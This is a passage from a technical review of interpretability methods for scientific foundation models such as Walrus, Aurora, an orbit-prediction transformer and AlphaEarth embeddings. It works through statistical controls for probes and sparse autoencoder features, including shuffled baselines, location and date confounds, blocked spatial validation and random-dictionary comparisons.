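Rosenfeld and Sonnewald summed each feature's activation over the whole area at every time step of one simulation, then computed the rank correlation between this total and the enstrophy. The best feature had a correlation of 0.85. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30. About 10% of the features, or some 2,250, exceeded this threshold (one figure caption gives 6%). They conclude that enstrophy does little to single out the features that matter, since many other quantities may correlate with it.

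They also checked whether features keep their roles in other simulations. They chose the ten features that best matched enstrophy across all simulations and mapped them in two flows whose viscosities differed by a factor of five. At time step 15 the maps were very similar. Feature 8245, for example, was active in the same set of columns in both flows. The similarity didn't last as the flows evolved, and in a third simulation the features showed hardly any coherent pattern.

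Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether this instability comes from Walrus or from their method, which covers one layer and one dictionary. They also warn that searching more than 20,000 features by eye risks confirmation bias. Other researchers have steered Walrus by changing its activations, which tests whether a direction affects the output, not only whether it correlates with something.

### When both series drift

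The threshold of 0.30 may also be too low, for a reason that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald don't discuss. In a two-dimensional flow like this one, with no outside force and periodic boundaries, the equations of motion give

dE/dt = −2ν ∫ |∇ω|² dx

where ν is the viscosity. The right-hand side is never positive, so enstrophy can only fall. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, and ordering the time steps by enstrophy is the same as ordering them backwards in time. A correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy is therefore also a correlation of −0.85 with the clock. Kinetic energy can only fall in such a flow too, so it would give exactly the same score. The test can't distinguish a feature for enstrophy from one for kinetic energy, or from any feature that fades as the flow settles down.

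Shuffling the time steps removes this drift from the enstrophy series. The shuffled series then show how well a feature matches a quantity without a trend, when the relevant comparison is with an unrelated quantity that has one. Even without a steady trend, smoothness alone raises the correlations that chance produces. If successive values within each series have a correlation of 0.9, then 100 time steps are worth only about

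100 × (1 − 0.9²) / (1 + 0.9²) ≈ 10

independent ones. The 1% threshold for a single feature then rises from 0.23 to about 0.7.

Neuroscientists know this problem well. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared the activity of 40,010 mouse neurons with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with the price, and 35% still did after a strict correction for the number of tests. When Meijer tested significance against shuffled prices, 41.5% of the neurons passed. When he instead used prices from other dates, which drift in the same way, only 5.6% passed, close to the 5% expected by chance.

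The replacement for full shuffling has to suit the kind of drift. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested for influence between learning programs from separate runs, which could not have affected one another. Each program explored less as it trained, so its actions drifted. A test based on full shuffling falsely detected influence in at least 99.95% of pairs in both games. Shifting one series in time, which preserves its smoothness, hardly helped. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time lowered the false-positive rate to about 5%, although it remained near 10% in a harder case with four learners.

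For Walrus, borrowing the enstrophy series from another simulation would be too weak a control, because enstrophy falls in every simulation and the time steps would rank in the same order. A better control would shuffle enstrophy values among simulations at the same time step, since a real enstrophy feature should be more active in flows that have more enstrophy at that moment. The best match across all simulations has a correlation of 0.88. If Rosenfeld and Sonnewald pooled the simulations to compute it, differences between flows contributed to the correlation, and drift over time is less likely to be the whole explanation.

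Another check is to map where a feature is active. An enstrophy feature should be active where the fluid spins fastest, but the feature with the correlation of 0.85 is active mainly along the right side of a channel between shear layers, so it doesn't simply mark high vorticity.

### Storms and heat in Aurora

Two studies of the weather model Aurora suggest that it represents ordinary variation well and extremes less well. In both studies, the method could have produced this result.

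Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, took activations from the narrowest part of a small version of Aurora, for a box around the United States. They summarized each embedding dimension by its mean, standard deviation and root mean square over the box, then applied principal component analysis. Over the year 2005, the first component explained 24.1% of the variance and separated winter from summer. This component barely changed when they resampled the days. Some of the seasonal pattern may come directly from the input, because Aurora receives an encoding of the time.

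For storms, they compared 30 calm days with 17 days in the 2005 hurricane season when the wind reached at least 24 m/s somewhere in the box. The two groups didn't form separate clusters on the leading components. The groups also overlapped along the difference between their averages, which is the simplest kind of concept vector.

The test doesn't establish a lack of linear separability, which is how Kasteleyn and Lucic describe the result. In a space with 46 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 47 points into any two groups, and these summaries probably have hundreds of dimensions or more. The result does show that storms don't dominate the variation over the box, which is unsurprising because a storm may cover only a small part of the box and so have little effect on its average. Kasteleyn and Lucic note other limits, including that they define a storm by wind speed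 alone, which doesn't distinguish a rotating storm from a gust.

Another part of their study suggests that Aurora does respond to storms. For the Great Storm of 1987, they traced the model's internal representation of Europe back to the input pixels that contributed most to it, which lay around the storm's centre and fronts. Masking the top 1% of pixels changed the pressure forecast for Europe 3.31 times as much as masking random ones. However, the random pixels came from the whole North Atlantic sector, and many were probably too far from Europe to affect a short forecast. Any method that chose pixels near Europe might therefore have had a larger effect than random masking.

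Richards and Balan (2026), in *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder*, fitted logistic probes to the output of Aurora's first stage. One probe distinguished land from sea with 99.87% accuracy, though Aurora receives a land–sea map as input. Others predicted whether the air temperature in patches of Europe exceeded a high percentile of its usual range. The share of patches above each threshold can be worked out from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

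| Threshold | Share of patches above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 51% | 0.925 | 0.939 |
| 90th percentile | 16% | 0.935 | 0.865 |
| 95th percentile | 9% | 0.897 | 0.813 |
| 99th percentile | 3% | 0.917 | 0.775 |

An ordinary logistic probe would tend to miss rare extremes even if the encoder represented all temperatures equally well, so Richards and Balan's results may not support their conclusion that the encoder underestimates these extremes. The probe classifies a patch as positive when it puts the probability above 50%. When half of all patches are positive, slight evidence is enough. When only 3% are, the evidence has to be more than 30 times as likely for an extreme patch as for an ordinary one, so the probe misses borderline cases while the patches it classifies as positive are still mostly correct.

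Lowering the alarm threshold would show how much of the lost recall comes from the probe. Researchers could also predict the temperature itself and check whether the errors grow in the hottest patches. More data would also help, because the study used only ten samples and most of the rarest cases could come from a single hot spell.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test because the correct law fits on one line. The gravitational force between a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

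F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict where the planets would be next. On new systems its R² was above 0.9999. Its error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

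Vafa and colleagues tested how the model generalizes from a few examples rather than probing its activations, because several sets of variables may be readable from the same network and a probe can't show which one it uses. They made 100 small datasets. In each, the output was a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset. A model that uses the Newtonian state should give similar outputs for orbits with similar states, but the copies often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

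Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the strength of the force, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to find the law behind its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. As a control, they used a simple predictor that looked up the two most similar known states, and its predictions led to the correct law all five times.

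The control had an advantage, though, because it received the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which the transformer couldn't infer from the positions because a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses. The formula was again wrong, so the missing masses are unlikely to explain the whole failure.

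### Kepler's variables instead of Newton's

The main reply to the sceptics is that a network without the textbook variables may use others that are equally valid. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) make this case for orbits in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first blame part of the original failure on the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions, which was to sort each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. The network began training with unrelated random vectors for neighbouring bins. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and this imprecision makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute.

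Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust. They varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed it for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

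The network with the long history has been interpreted as Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. It fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian network. Someone who probed it only for force might conclude that it had failed to learn physics, even though it had learned a different correct description.

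The table also supports the sceptics. Each network has an R² of about 0.9 for the variables that it supposedly doesn't use, and studies of satellite embeddings count scores like that as successes. Even the near-perfect score for force is weaker evidence than it seems. For a short time step Δt, the acceleration a satisfies

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is now the planet's position. Liu and colleagues' simulations don't vary the masses, so force and acceleration are interchangeable. Force is then roughly a weighted sum of three positions, of which the short-history network receives two and predicts the third. If all three are readable in the same layer, so is the force, whatever rule the network used to make its prediction.

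The reply also applies to Walrus and Aurora. Walrus can predict the next state of a fluid without the total enstrophy, because what happens at each point depends on the velocity and pressure there. Aurora can forecast a storm from pressure, wind and humidity without a separate category for storms. Vafa and colleagues report something similar for networks trained on the board game Othello. When the networks reconstructed the board incorrectly, the legal moves on the wrong board often still matched those on the real one. The networks had apparently kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost other details.

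But the reply is hard to refute, since a researcher can propose another set of variables after every failed match. It becomes testable when the proposed variables lead to different predictions. Liu and colleagues expect a network that fits ellipses to fail on unfamiliar kinds of motion, but they didn't test this. One test would be to give the planet a sudden push in mid-orbit. A network that computes force from the last two positions should predict the new orbit once both positions come after the push. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions should make errors for much longer, because its input would still include positions from the old orbit.

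## Whether geography or the input data could explain the match

Satellite images contain clues about where and when they were taken. Snow, bare trees and long shadows suggest a northern winter, which is enough to make a fair guess at the temperature. A probe could therefore predict temperature from an embedding that encodes only the rough place and season. It could also succeed because the variable was in the model's input, or because the developers trained the model to reproduce it. Researchers can run a control for each possibility to show how high the probe could score for that reason alone.

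### Variables that are in the input

Some variables, such as NDVI, are calculated directly from the input bands. The control for these is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw input. If that probe does as well as the one on the embedding, the embedding's score is not evidence that the network learned the variable. If the embedding does clearly better, the network has made the variable easier to read, for example by computing a ratio that a weighted sum of bands can't reproduce.

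Brown and colleagues ran a similar comparison between AlphaEarth and simpler ways of summarizing satellite images. One of their targets was emissivity, which measures how efficiently a surface emits thermal radiation. AlphaEarth's embeddings reached an R² of 0.72. MOSAIKS, which passes images through untrained random filters, reached 0.69, so the trained network added very little.

The evapotranspiration comparison is more favourable to AlphaEarth, which far outperformed MOSAIKS and every other method. The reference values come from models that run on Landsat images, which are also one of AlphaEarth's inputs. The information was therefore available in the input data, and AlphaEarth extracted much more of it than the simple methods did.

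The probe targets in the Moroccan study were summaries of the input too. But El Moussaoui and colleagues also compared the embeddings with the satellite series on a practical task, identifying how farmers irrigate their fields. The best accuracy was 0.87 with the series and 0.85 with the embeddings, so the embeddings kept most of the information useful for this task in a much shorter form.

### Variables that the model learned to reproduce

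Controlling for training targets mostly means reading the model's documentation. In *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, Rahman's study of 26 variables, the five highest scores are for dew point, air temperature, elevation, and daytime and night-time surface temperature. The first three were training targets. Daytime surface temperature is closely related to Landsat's thermal band, which was both an input and a target. Brown and colleagues removed Landsat's night-time images, but their targets included monthly minimum air temperature, which should closely follow night-time surface temperature.

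Accounts conflict on whether MODIS surface temperature was a training target, and the dataset's catalogue entry doesn't settle the question. The answer matters little for Rahman's results because of the thermal band, but a change between model versions matters more for other tests. Google explains in the catalogue entry that the released embeddings come from version 2.1 of the model, whereas the paper evaluates version 2.0. Version 2.1 was also trained to reproduce a US government crop map, so probing it for American crops partly tests a training target.

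Learning to reproduce the target variables can also help a model capture other variables that depend on them. ERA5-Land's soil moisture was not a target, but ERA5-Land computes it with a physics model whose inputs include rainfall and air temperature, both of which AlphaEarth learned to reproduce.

Retraining the model without the target would be a stronger control. Brown and colleagues trained versions of AlphaEarth on a growing set of targets, adding elevation, climate and gravity data as one group, and compared the versions on mapping tasks. Probing the versions from before and after that group was added would show how much of the near-perfect score for air temperature comes from training on it as a target.

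### Latitude, elevation and season

Two variables that both depend on latitude correlate with each other even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose the correlation with latitude is −0.9 for temperature and −0.8 for an embedding dimension. If latitude is their only link, the correlation between temperature and the dimension is (−0.9) × (−0.8) = 0.72. The dimension would then explain 52% of the variation in temperature, even though it contains no information about temperature beyond what latitude provides.

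Now suppose that the observed correlation is slightly higher, at 0.80. The partial correlation shows how much of it remains after removing the linear effect of latitude from both variables:

r = (r_TE − r_TL r_EL) / √[(1 − r_TL²)(1 − r_EL²)]

= (0.80 − 0.72) / √(0.19 × 0.36) ≈ 0.31

On its own, the dimension explains 64% of the variation in temperature. Latitude alone explains 81%, and adding the dimension raises this only to 83%.

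Some of the variables that Mocharla and Patel probed are especially easy to predict in this way. Surface pressure has a standard deviation of about 61 hectopascals (hPa) in their data. Passing weather systems usually change the pressure at a place by 10 or 20 hPa, whereas climbing 500 m lowers it by almost 60 hPa, so most of the variation must come from altitude. Solar radiation depends heavily on latitude and date. At 50° north, the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere averages about 480 watts per square metre on the June solstice and about 85 on the December solstice.

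As a control, researchers can train a probe on only latitude, longitude, elevation and day of the year, then measure how much the score improves when they add the embedding. The control probe should be able to fit curves, since climate doesn't change linearly from the equator to the poles. Date matters as much as place for variables with a yearly cycle. For example, the day of the year alone would predict much of the variation in sea-ice extent, which is why GraphCast's sea-ice features are hard to interpret.

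Brown and colleagues included two location baselines, one with coordinates and one with coordinates and elevation. Neither exceeded an R² of 0.5 for emissivity, so location doesn't explain AlphaEarth's 0.72, though simple image features nearly do. The location baselines also scored far lower than AlphaEarth on evapotranspiration, but that comparison was unfair because they included no information about the time of year. Each reference value was the total for a randomly chosen month, and evapotranspiration is much higher in summer than in winter. AlphaEarth produced an embedding for that specific month.

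Geography could still explain the match even though AlphaEarth doesn't receive coordinates, because the images contain geographic clues. To do well at identifying American trees, AlphaEarth needed about 100 times as much training data as a model with access to coordinates. Its developers suggest this may be because it has to learn climate gradients from examples.

A location control can also remove too much. Latitude affects temperature through sunlight, so even a perfect representation of temperature would lose most of its apparent value once latitude was in the baseline. A fairer test would check whether the embedding predicts departures from normal, such as a day that was unusually warm for that place and date. Mocharla and Patel's images would suit this test because the dataset covers each place at four times of the year. Subtracting each place's average from its embeddings and ERA5 values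 would remove the effects of latitude, altitude and everything else that stays fixed. The researchers would then only have to control for the season.

### Why random splits flatter a probe

Researchers usually test a probe on randomly held-out samples. With geographic data, most of these samples have close neighbours in the training set, so a probe can score well by identifying the area a sample comes from.

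The possible gain depends on how quickly the variable changes with distance. Suppose the correlation between two places d kilometres apart is e^(−d/500). It then falls to 1/e, or about 0.37, at 500 km, a distance known as the correlation length. The best prediction from the nearest known value alone has an R² equal to the square of the correlation:

| Distance to the nearest training sample | R² from that sample alone |
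|---|---|
| 2.75 km | 0.99 |
| 85 km | 0.71 |
| 500 km | 0.14 |
| 1,000 km | 0.02 |

The first distance is the spacing of Rahman's sampling grid. A random split of such data would allow near-perfect scores for this variable without using any physical information.

Rahman's training and test samples also overlap more directly. The random forests used 700,000 samples drawn from all seven years together, with four fifths used for training in each round. By simple probability, about a quarter of the test samples come from a place that is also in the training set for another year. Elevation and soil properties are the same in both years, so the probe may have been trained on the correct value for that place. Soil moisture has a similar problem because each ERA5-Land cell covers 16 points of the sampling grid, which all have the same value in a given year. About half of the test samples share both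 cell and year with at least one training sample.

Linear probes are less likely to memorise local values this way, since 64 weights can't store the typical values of thousands of neighbourhoods. They can still learn broad gradients, such as a north-south one.

### Blocked validation

In spatially blocked validation, researchers divide the map into blocks and assign each whole block to either the training or the test set, so neighbouring locations mostly end up in the same set. Brown and colleagues did this on a small scale for crop plots in Ethiopia. They grouped all plots within 1.28 km of each other, including plots connected only through a chain of others, and kept each group in the same set.

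Rahman assigned the 2° by 2° blocks to five sets and used each set once as the test data. Because a block contains the same places in every year, this also removes the overlap between years. The transformer's R² fell by less than 0.02 for 18 of the 26 variables. The drop was 0.002 for elevation and NDVI, but 0.066 for rainfall in the wettest month and 0.046 for clay content. For the random forests, Rahman ran the blocked test only on the top ten variables, where the average drop was 0.009.

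Rahman concludes that the embeddings encode physical structure rather than exploiting spatial proximity, and contrasts the small drops with earlier findings, including a 2020 study by Ploton and colleagues whose title reports that spatial validation reveals "poor predictive performance" in large-scale ecological mapping models. But at 40° north, every test point in a 2° block is within about 85 km of the block's edge, and nearly every block borders training blocks. In the example above, a single value 85 km away still gives an R² of 0.71, and a probe can combine many such values.

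Larger blocks would separate the training and test data better, but they can make the test too strict. If researchers hold out the whole of the Rocky Mountains, the probe has to predict conditions absent from its training data. It may then fail even if the embedding represents those conditions well, just as the leaf-area direction from simulated forests failed on dense spruce. The right block size depends on how the probe will be used. Blocked validation will understate how well a probe fills gaps between existing field measurements, because those gaps are close to its training data. The harder test is needed if researchers want to use the probe on another continent or show that it measures the same physical quantity everywhere.

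Distance on the map is also only a rough guide to how unfamiliar a place is. Meyer and Pebesma devised an alternative, the area of applicability, which Benson and colleagues tested on Earth embeddings. It measures how far a test pixel lies from the nearest training pixels in the embedding, giving more weight to the dimensions that matter most for the prediction. A distant valley with a familiar landscape can then fall inside the area, while a nearby salt lake falls outside. Researchers could report scores separately for pixels inside and outside the area. However, Benson and colleagues point out that the measure can mislead when one dimension mixes unrelated concepts. For example, if a dimension responds to both water and trees, a canopy-height model trained on forests may seem reliable over a lake.

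Blocked validation doesn't replace the location control. A probe that has learned only that the north is colder will also do well in blocks it wasn't trained on, because the same pattern holds there.

### Untrained encoders and shuffled labels

An untrained encoder is a copy of the network with random weights. It receives the same images, so its embeddings also contain geographic clues and traces of the input bands. The difference between its score and the trained network's shows what training contributed. This control is easy to run on the public models that Mocharla and Patel studied. It is harder to run on AlphaEarth because its developers published the embeddings but not the network.

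Shuffled labels test the probe rather than the network. The idea comes from the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019) used with language models. As Mocharla and Patel describe it, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its score from the score on the real ones. If this difference, called selectivity, is small, the probe may be memorizing its training data rather than using information in the embedding.

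Mocharla and Patel's linear probes were unlikely to memorize their labels. A linear probe with d weights, fitted to n random labels, explains on average about d/n of their variation. A network of this size produces 384 numbers per image, so with 50,000 images that is less than 1%, and the expected score on new images is zero or slightly below. Selectivity is therefore almost the same as the ordinary test score. Shuffling the labels also breaks any link between the embedding and the weather data that runs through latitude, altitude or season, so high selectivity shows that the two are connected but does not identify which link connects them.

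A more demanding control would replace the real labels with random maps that are as smooth as the real temperature map. A probe could predict these maps well only by using location. This control is the geographic counterpart of comparing mouse neurons with Bitcoin prices from other dates.

For the shuffled-label test, Mocharla and Patel tuned the ridge penalty separately for DINO, MoCo and MAE. DINO kept its large lead, so the shared penalty in the main comparison can't be the only reason the other two scored so poorly.

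### Which controls the studies ran

The table compares the two probing studies with AlphaEarth's original evaluation, for which only the tests on emissivity and evapotranspiration count here.

| Control | Rahman | Mocharla and Patel | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw input | No | No | Similar (simple image features) |
| Variable was not a training target | Only for some variables | Yes | Yes |
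| Probe on location alone | No | No | Yes |
| Probe on location and date | No | No | No |
| Untrained encoder | No | No | Similar (MOSAIKS) |
| Shuffled labels | No | Yes, for three models | No |
| Spatial separation of training and test data | 2° blocks | None described | Points at least 1.28 km apart |

As Rahman concludes, AlphaEarth's embeddings can be used to predict many environmental variables well across the United States, including in blocks without training data. The high scores for temperature, elevation and vegetation indices are weak evidence that the model inferred these variables on its own, because they were training targets or closely related to the input. Soil, night lights and population were neither, so their scores would be better evidence, except that geography could explain part of them. The soil maps were also produced by machine learning, so matching them is weaker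 evidence than matching field samples.

Of Mocharla and Patel's findings, the difference between DINO and the other two models is the hardest to explain by geography or the input data. All three models learned from the same images, with the same geographic clues, so the training method must affect how easily a probe can read information related to the weather. It is still unclear whether that information is about the weather on the day or only the usual climate of the place. The same doubt applies to TerraMind, which has the highest linear score but wasn't part of the shuffled-label test.

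Evidence from changes at a fixed place, such as Young and Keshav's Iowa fields that switched crops, avoids much of the problem.

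## Whether a trained sparse autoencoder does better than a random one

If the features of a sparse autoencoder match known quantities because training found meaningful directions, random directions should match those quantities less well. Benson and colleagues compared trained and random dictionaries on AlphaEarth and Tessera embeddings. The trained dictionary reconstructed the embeddings far better, but the random one did about as well on the measures researchers use to judge whether features have clear meanings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports mostly modest gaps between trained and random versions on language models.

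### One dictionary for the whole world

Benson and colleagues sampled 210,000 patches of land, each 640 m across, and collected both models' 2024 embeddings for them. They trained their dictionaries on about 100,000 patches, scored them on another 100,000 and used the rest for validation. These dictionaries cover the whole world, while Young and Keshav's are regional. The main ones have 1,024 features, with an average of 16 active per pixel.

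They compared three kinds of SAE. The first penalizes activation size, and the second uses the BatchTopK rule. The third, Matryoshka, adds a loss term to BatchTopK that makes the first 205 features reconstruct the embedding alone, which should push broad concepts into those features.

The control is the frozen-decoder baseline, here a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 random directions and a trained encoder.

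The ground truth was 14 categorical maps of things such as roads, land cover, soils and landforms, and three continuous maps of canopy height, elevation and grassland productivity. Benson and colleagues scored single features only against the categorical maps, using their 20 concept groups, such as water and cropland.

### Reconstruction

The trained dictionaries are clearly better at reconstructing the embeddings. The table gives the share of variance each method leaves unexplained when it uses about 16 numbers per pixel.

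| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| Matryoshka | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| SAE with a penalty on activation size | 6.6% | 17% |
| 16 strongest principal components of each pixel | 12% | 28% |
| Random dictionary | 22% | 47% |
| First 16 principal components | 30% | 48% |
| 16 embedding dimensions with the largest variance | 68% | 88% |

On AlphaEarth, the random dictionary does better than the first 16 principal components, even though principal component analysis fits its directions to the data. The random dictionary does better because it can use a different 16 of its 1,024 directions for each pixel, while the first 16 components are the same for every pixel.

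Principal components do much better when the selection can also vary by pixel. Using each pixel's 16 strongest components out of all 64 in AlphaEarth reduces the unexplained share from 30% to 12%. This baseline is stronger than the random dictionary, and it cuts the trained SAE's advantage from about eightfold to about fourfold. On Tessera, the advantage falls from more than fivefold to a little over threefold.

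Random directions do worse on wider embeddings. With 16 active features, a random dictionary of 4,096 directions explains 15% of the variance in OlmoEarth's 768-number embeddings, compared with 65% for a trained one. With 192 active features, the gap narrows, with the random dictionary explaining 60% and the trained one 87%.

Good reconstruction shows that the learned directions fit the embeddings, but not that any of them has a physical meaning. A dictionary could compress the data well with directions that nobody can interpret.

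### A score that random directions can match

To assess what each feature represents, Benson and colleagues counted how many of the 20 concept groups it matches, using their AUROC thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35. In AlphaEarth, a raw embedding dimension matches a median of 12 groups and a principal component matches nine. Of the 672 Matryoshka SAE features that separate at least one class better than chance, 88% match at most one group. The SAE therefore appears to separate concepts that are mixed together in the embedding dimensions.

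However, 80% of the features match no group, only 8% match exactly one, and the other 12% match several. Some of the multiple matches are legitimate because the groups overlap geographically. For example, peat soils often lie under wetlands.

The random dictionary scores 89% on the same count. It also has more features that match at least one group, 234 against Matryoshka's 136. The trained BatchTopK autoencoder scores slightly higher than the random dictionary, at 94%. This is the closer comparison, because the two have the same design except for the random dictionary's frozen directions. On Tessera, the random dictionary scores 97% and Matryoshka 93%.

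Features from the random dictionary are also about as spatially detailed as trained SAE features. A typical AlphaEarth dimension has a correlation length of 1,240 km. Trained SAE features vary over much shorter distances, with correlation lengths of 20 to 33 km, compared with 23 km for the random dictionary.

### Why sparsity is enough

A short calculation explains the tie. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and it is on for a share a of the pixels in a class and a share b of all other pixels. Draw one pixel from each set. The class pixel ranks higher if the feature is on there and off at the other pixel, which has probability a(1 − b). The pixels tie if the feature is on at both or off at both, and a tie counts half. Therefore

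AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

An AUROC of 0.65 requires a gap of 30 percentage points between a and b. Real activations differ in strength, which breaks ties between active pixels, but a feature still has to be active on at least 30% of the class to reach an AUROC of 0.65.

Few features in a sparse code can cover 30% of a class. With 16 of 1,024 features active per pixel, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. Even if all of those pixels belong to one class, they make up at least 30% of it only if the class covers about 5% of the sample or less. If the class covers 20% of the sample, the feature is active on 8% of the class and has an AUROC of 0.54. The count does not include this feature as a match, although it has no false positives.

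A feature that rarely reaches the threshold for one group will hardly ever reach it for several. This applies equally to learned and random dictionaries, because the argument does not depend on the dictionary's directions.

Raw dimensions have the opposite problem, because they have a different value at almost every pixel. If the values follow a bell curve with the same spread inside and outside a class, an AUROC of 0.65 requires the averages inside and outside to differ by only about 0.55 standard deviations. Many land-cover types will differ from other pixels by that much on a dimension that mainly reflects climate, so a median of 12 matches is less surprising than it may seem.

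The formula also explains why a specific feature can be a poor detector. Benson and colleagues selected the most specific matching feature for each concept group, then did the same with raw dimensions. The raw dimensions separated their own group better, with an average AUROC of 0.84 against 0.75, even though each matched a median of eight groups. An on-off feature needs a gap of 68 percentage points to reach 0.84, which is hard if it covers only the part of the class in one region.

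A regional dictionary can do better. The corn feature that Young and Keshav found in Iowa is active on 40% of the pixels in one area, and 91% of those pixels are corn. Corn covers 45% of the area, so the feature is active on 0.40 × 0.91 / 0.45 = 81% of the corn and on about 7% of everything else. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.87. Features in a dictionary for one farming region can be active far more often because they don't have to represent deserts and rainforests too.

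Young and Keshav also compared features with raw dimensions on 100 areas of the US Corn Belt. Their corn and soy features have median F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.92. The best raw dimensions reach 0.92 and 0.90 if researchers set a new threshold for each area, but 0.90 and 0.87 with a single threshold for all areas. The corn feature does better than the single-threshold raw dimension in 71 areas, and the soy feature does better in 98. The main advantage of a feature here is that researchers don't have to adjust it for each area.

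### Scores that favour the trained dictionary

Some other scores do separate the two dictionaries. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 159 map classes at least one feature can identify with an AUROC of 0.60 or more:

| Representation of AlphaEarth | Classes identified |
|---|---|
| Principal components | 153 |
| Raw dimensions | 151 |
| Matryoshka | 146 |
| BatchTopK | 140 |
| Random dictionary with a trained encoder | 129 |
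| Random dictionary with an untrained encoder | 120 |
| SAE with a penalty on activation size | 111 |

BatchTopK covers 11 more classes than its random counterpart, but one trained SAE covers fewer than either random dictionary. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly due to chance. None of the SAEs covers as many classes as the raw embedding.

Two further scores measure whether the places where a feature is strongly active resemble each other. One compares satellite images of the places, and the other compares their locations. Betti and colleagues had used both scores on models that turn coordinates into embeddings. Trained dictionaries average higher than random ones on both scores and for both embeddings.

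The margin is modest, however. On AlphaEarth, the location score is 0.140 for BatchTopK and 0.102 for the random dictionary, while a feature that is equally active everywhere would score 0.008. The random dictionary therefore gets about 70% of BatchTopK's improvement over that baseline without learning any directions. The location score is also higher for features confined to one region, whatever they represent there.

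### Leading features and quantities that are present everywhere

Many of the strongest features are regional. Six Matryoshka features account for 40% of the squared activation in AlphaEarth's sparse code. Benson and colleagues compared the dictionary's 1,024 directions with the six leading principal components. For five of the components, the closest direction belonged to one of these six features. The cosine between component and direction, which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.51 and 0.79. The best match among 1,024 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.41.

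A principal component has positive and negative values, but the activations of these features are non-negative, so a single feature can cover only one end of a component. In effect, the SAE splits a global gradient into regional pieces. For example, the first component varies across the globe, but the matching feature is active mainly in boreal regions.

In AlphaEarth, 91% of the variance lies between patches and 9% within them, so an SAE trained to minimize reconstruction error will first use its directions for the large differences between parts of the world.

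This matters for a quantity such as temperature, which has a value everywhere. Benson and colleagues didn't compare features with temperature, but we can calculate the effect of sparsity in a simple case. If temperature follows a bell curve over the sample and a feature is active on exactly the warmest 1.6% of pixels, the feature can explain only about 10% of the variation in temperature. It is zero at all the other pixels, so it can't distinguish cold places from mild ones.

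The sparse code as a whole can still contain the temperature. Suppose a linear probe with weights w and constant c predicts it from the embedding. Applied to the SAE's reconstruction x̂, the same probe gives

w·x̂ + c = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + z₁₀₂₄(w·d₁₀₂₄) + w·b + c

where zⱼ is the activation of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and b is the decoder's constant. Each active feature raises or lowers the prediction by its activation times a fixed number. As long as the reconstruction preserves the direction that the probe uses, the temperature remains readable, but it is spread over many features.

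A researcher who searched the autoencoder's dictionary for a temperature feature might instead find one feature for the tropics and another for boreal forest. Either might correlate with temperature without representing it, and neither would show how well the embedding records temperature. A linear probe is better for measuring that. Sparse features suit things that are present in some places and absent in others, such as water or a burn scar.

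### Climate zones and random divisions of the forest

Regional features may still be useful if they divide a broad class into meaningful types. Benson and colleagues picked three Matryoshka features that are active mainly on woody vegetation and looked up the climate at the 2,000 patches where each was most active. For one feature, 80% of the patches have a tropical rainforest climate, about 16 times that climate's share of all test patches. For another, 91% have subarctic or cool continental climates. The third feature's patches are concentrated in hot semi-arid and savanna climates.

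To test such divisions more strictly, they assigned every forest patch to one of up to six features. They then compared the resulting groups with maps of biomes and of potential natural vegetation, the plants that would grow without human land use. As a control, they 50 times divided the same patches at random into compact areas of the same sizes as the groups.

The random divisions agreed with the maps about as well as the features did. The p-values were 0.31 for biomes and 0.14 for potential vegetation, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Climate and vegetation zones are large and continuous, so almost any compact piece of forest lies mostly in one of them. The climate match is therefore no evidence that the features do more than divide the forest by location, though the result doesn't prove that this is all they do.

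The random dictionary also produces climate-specific features. For its best woody-vegetation features, 98% to 99% of the top patches are in the matching climates, compared with 93% to 96% for the best Matryoshka features.

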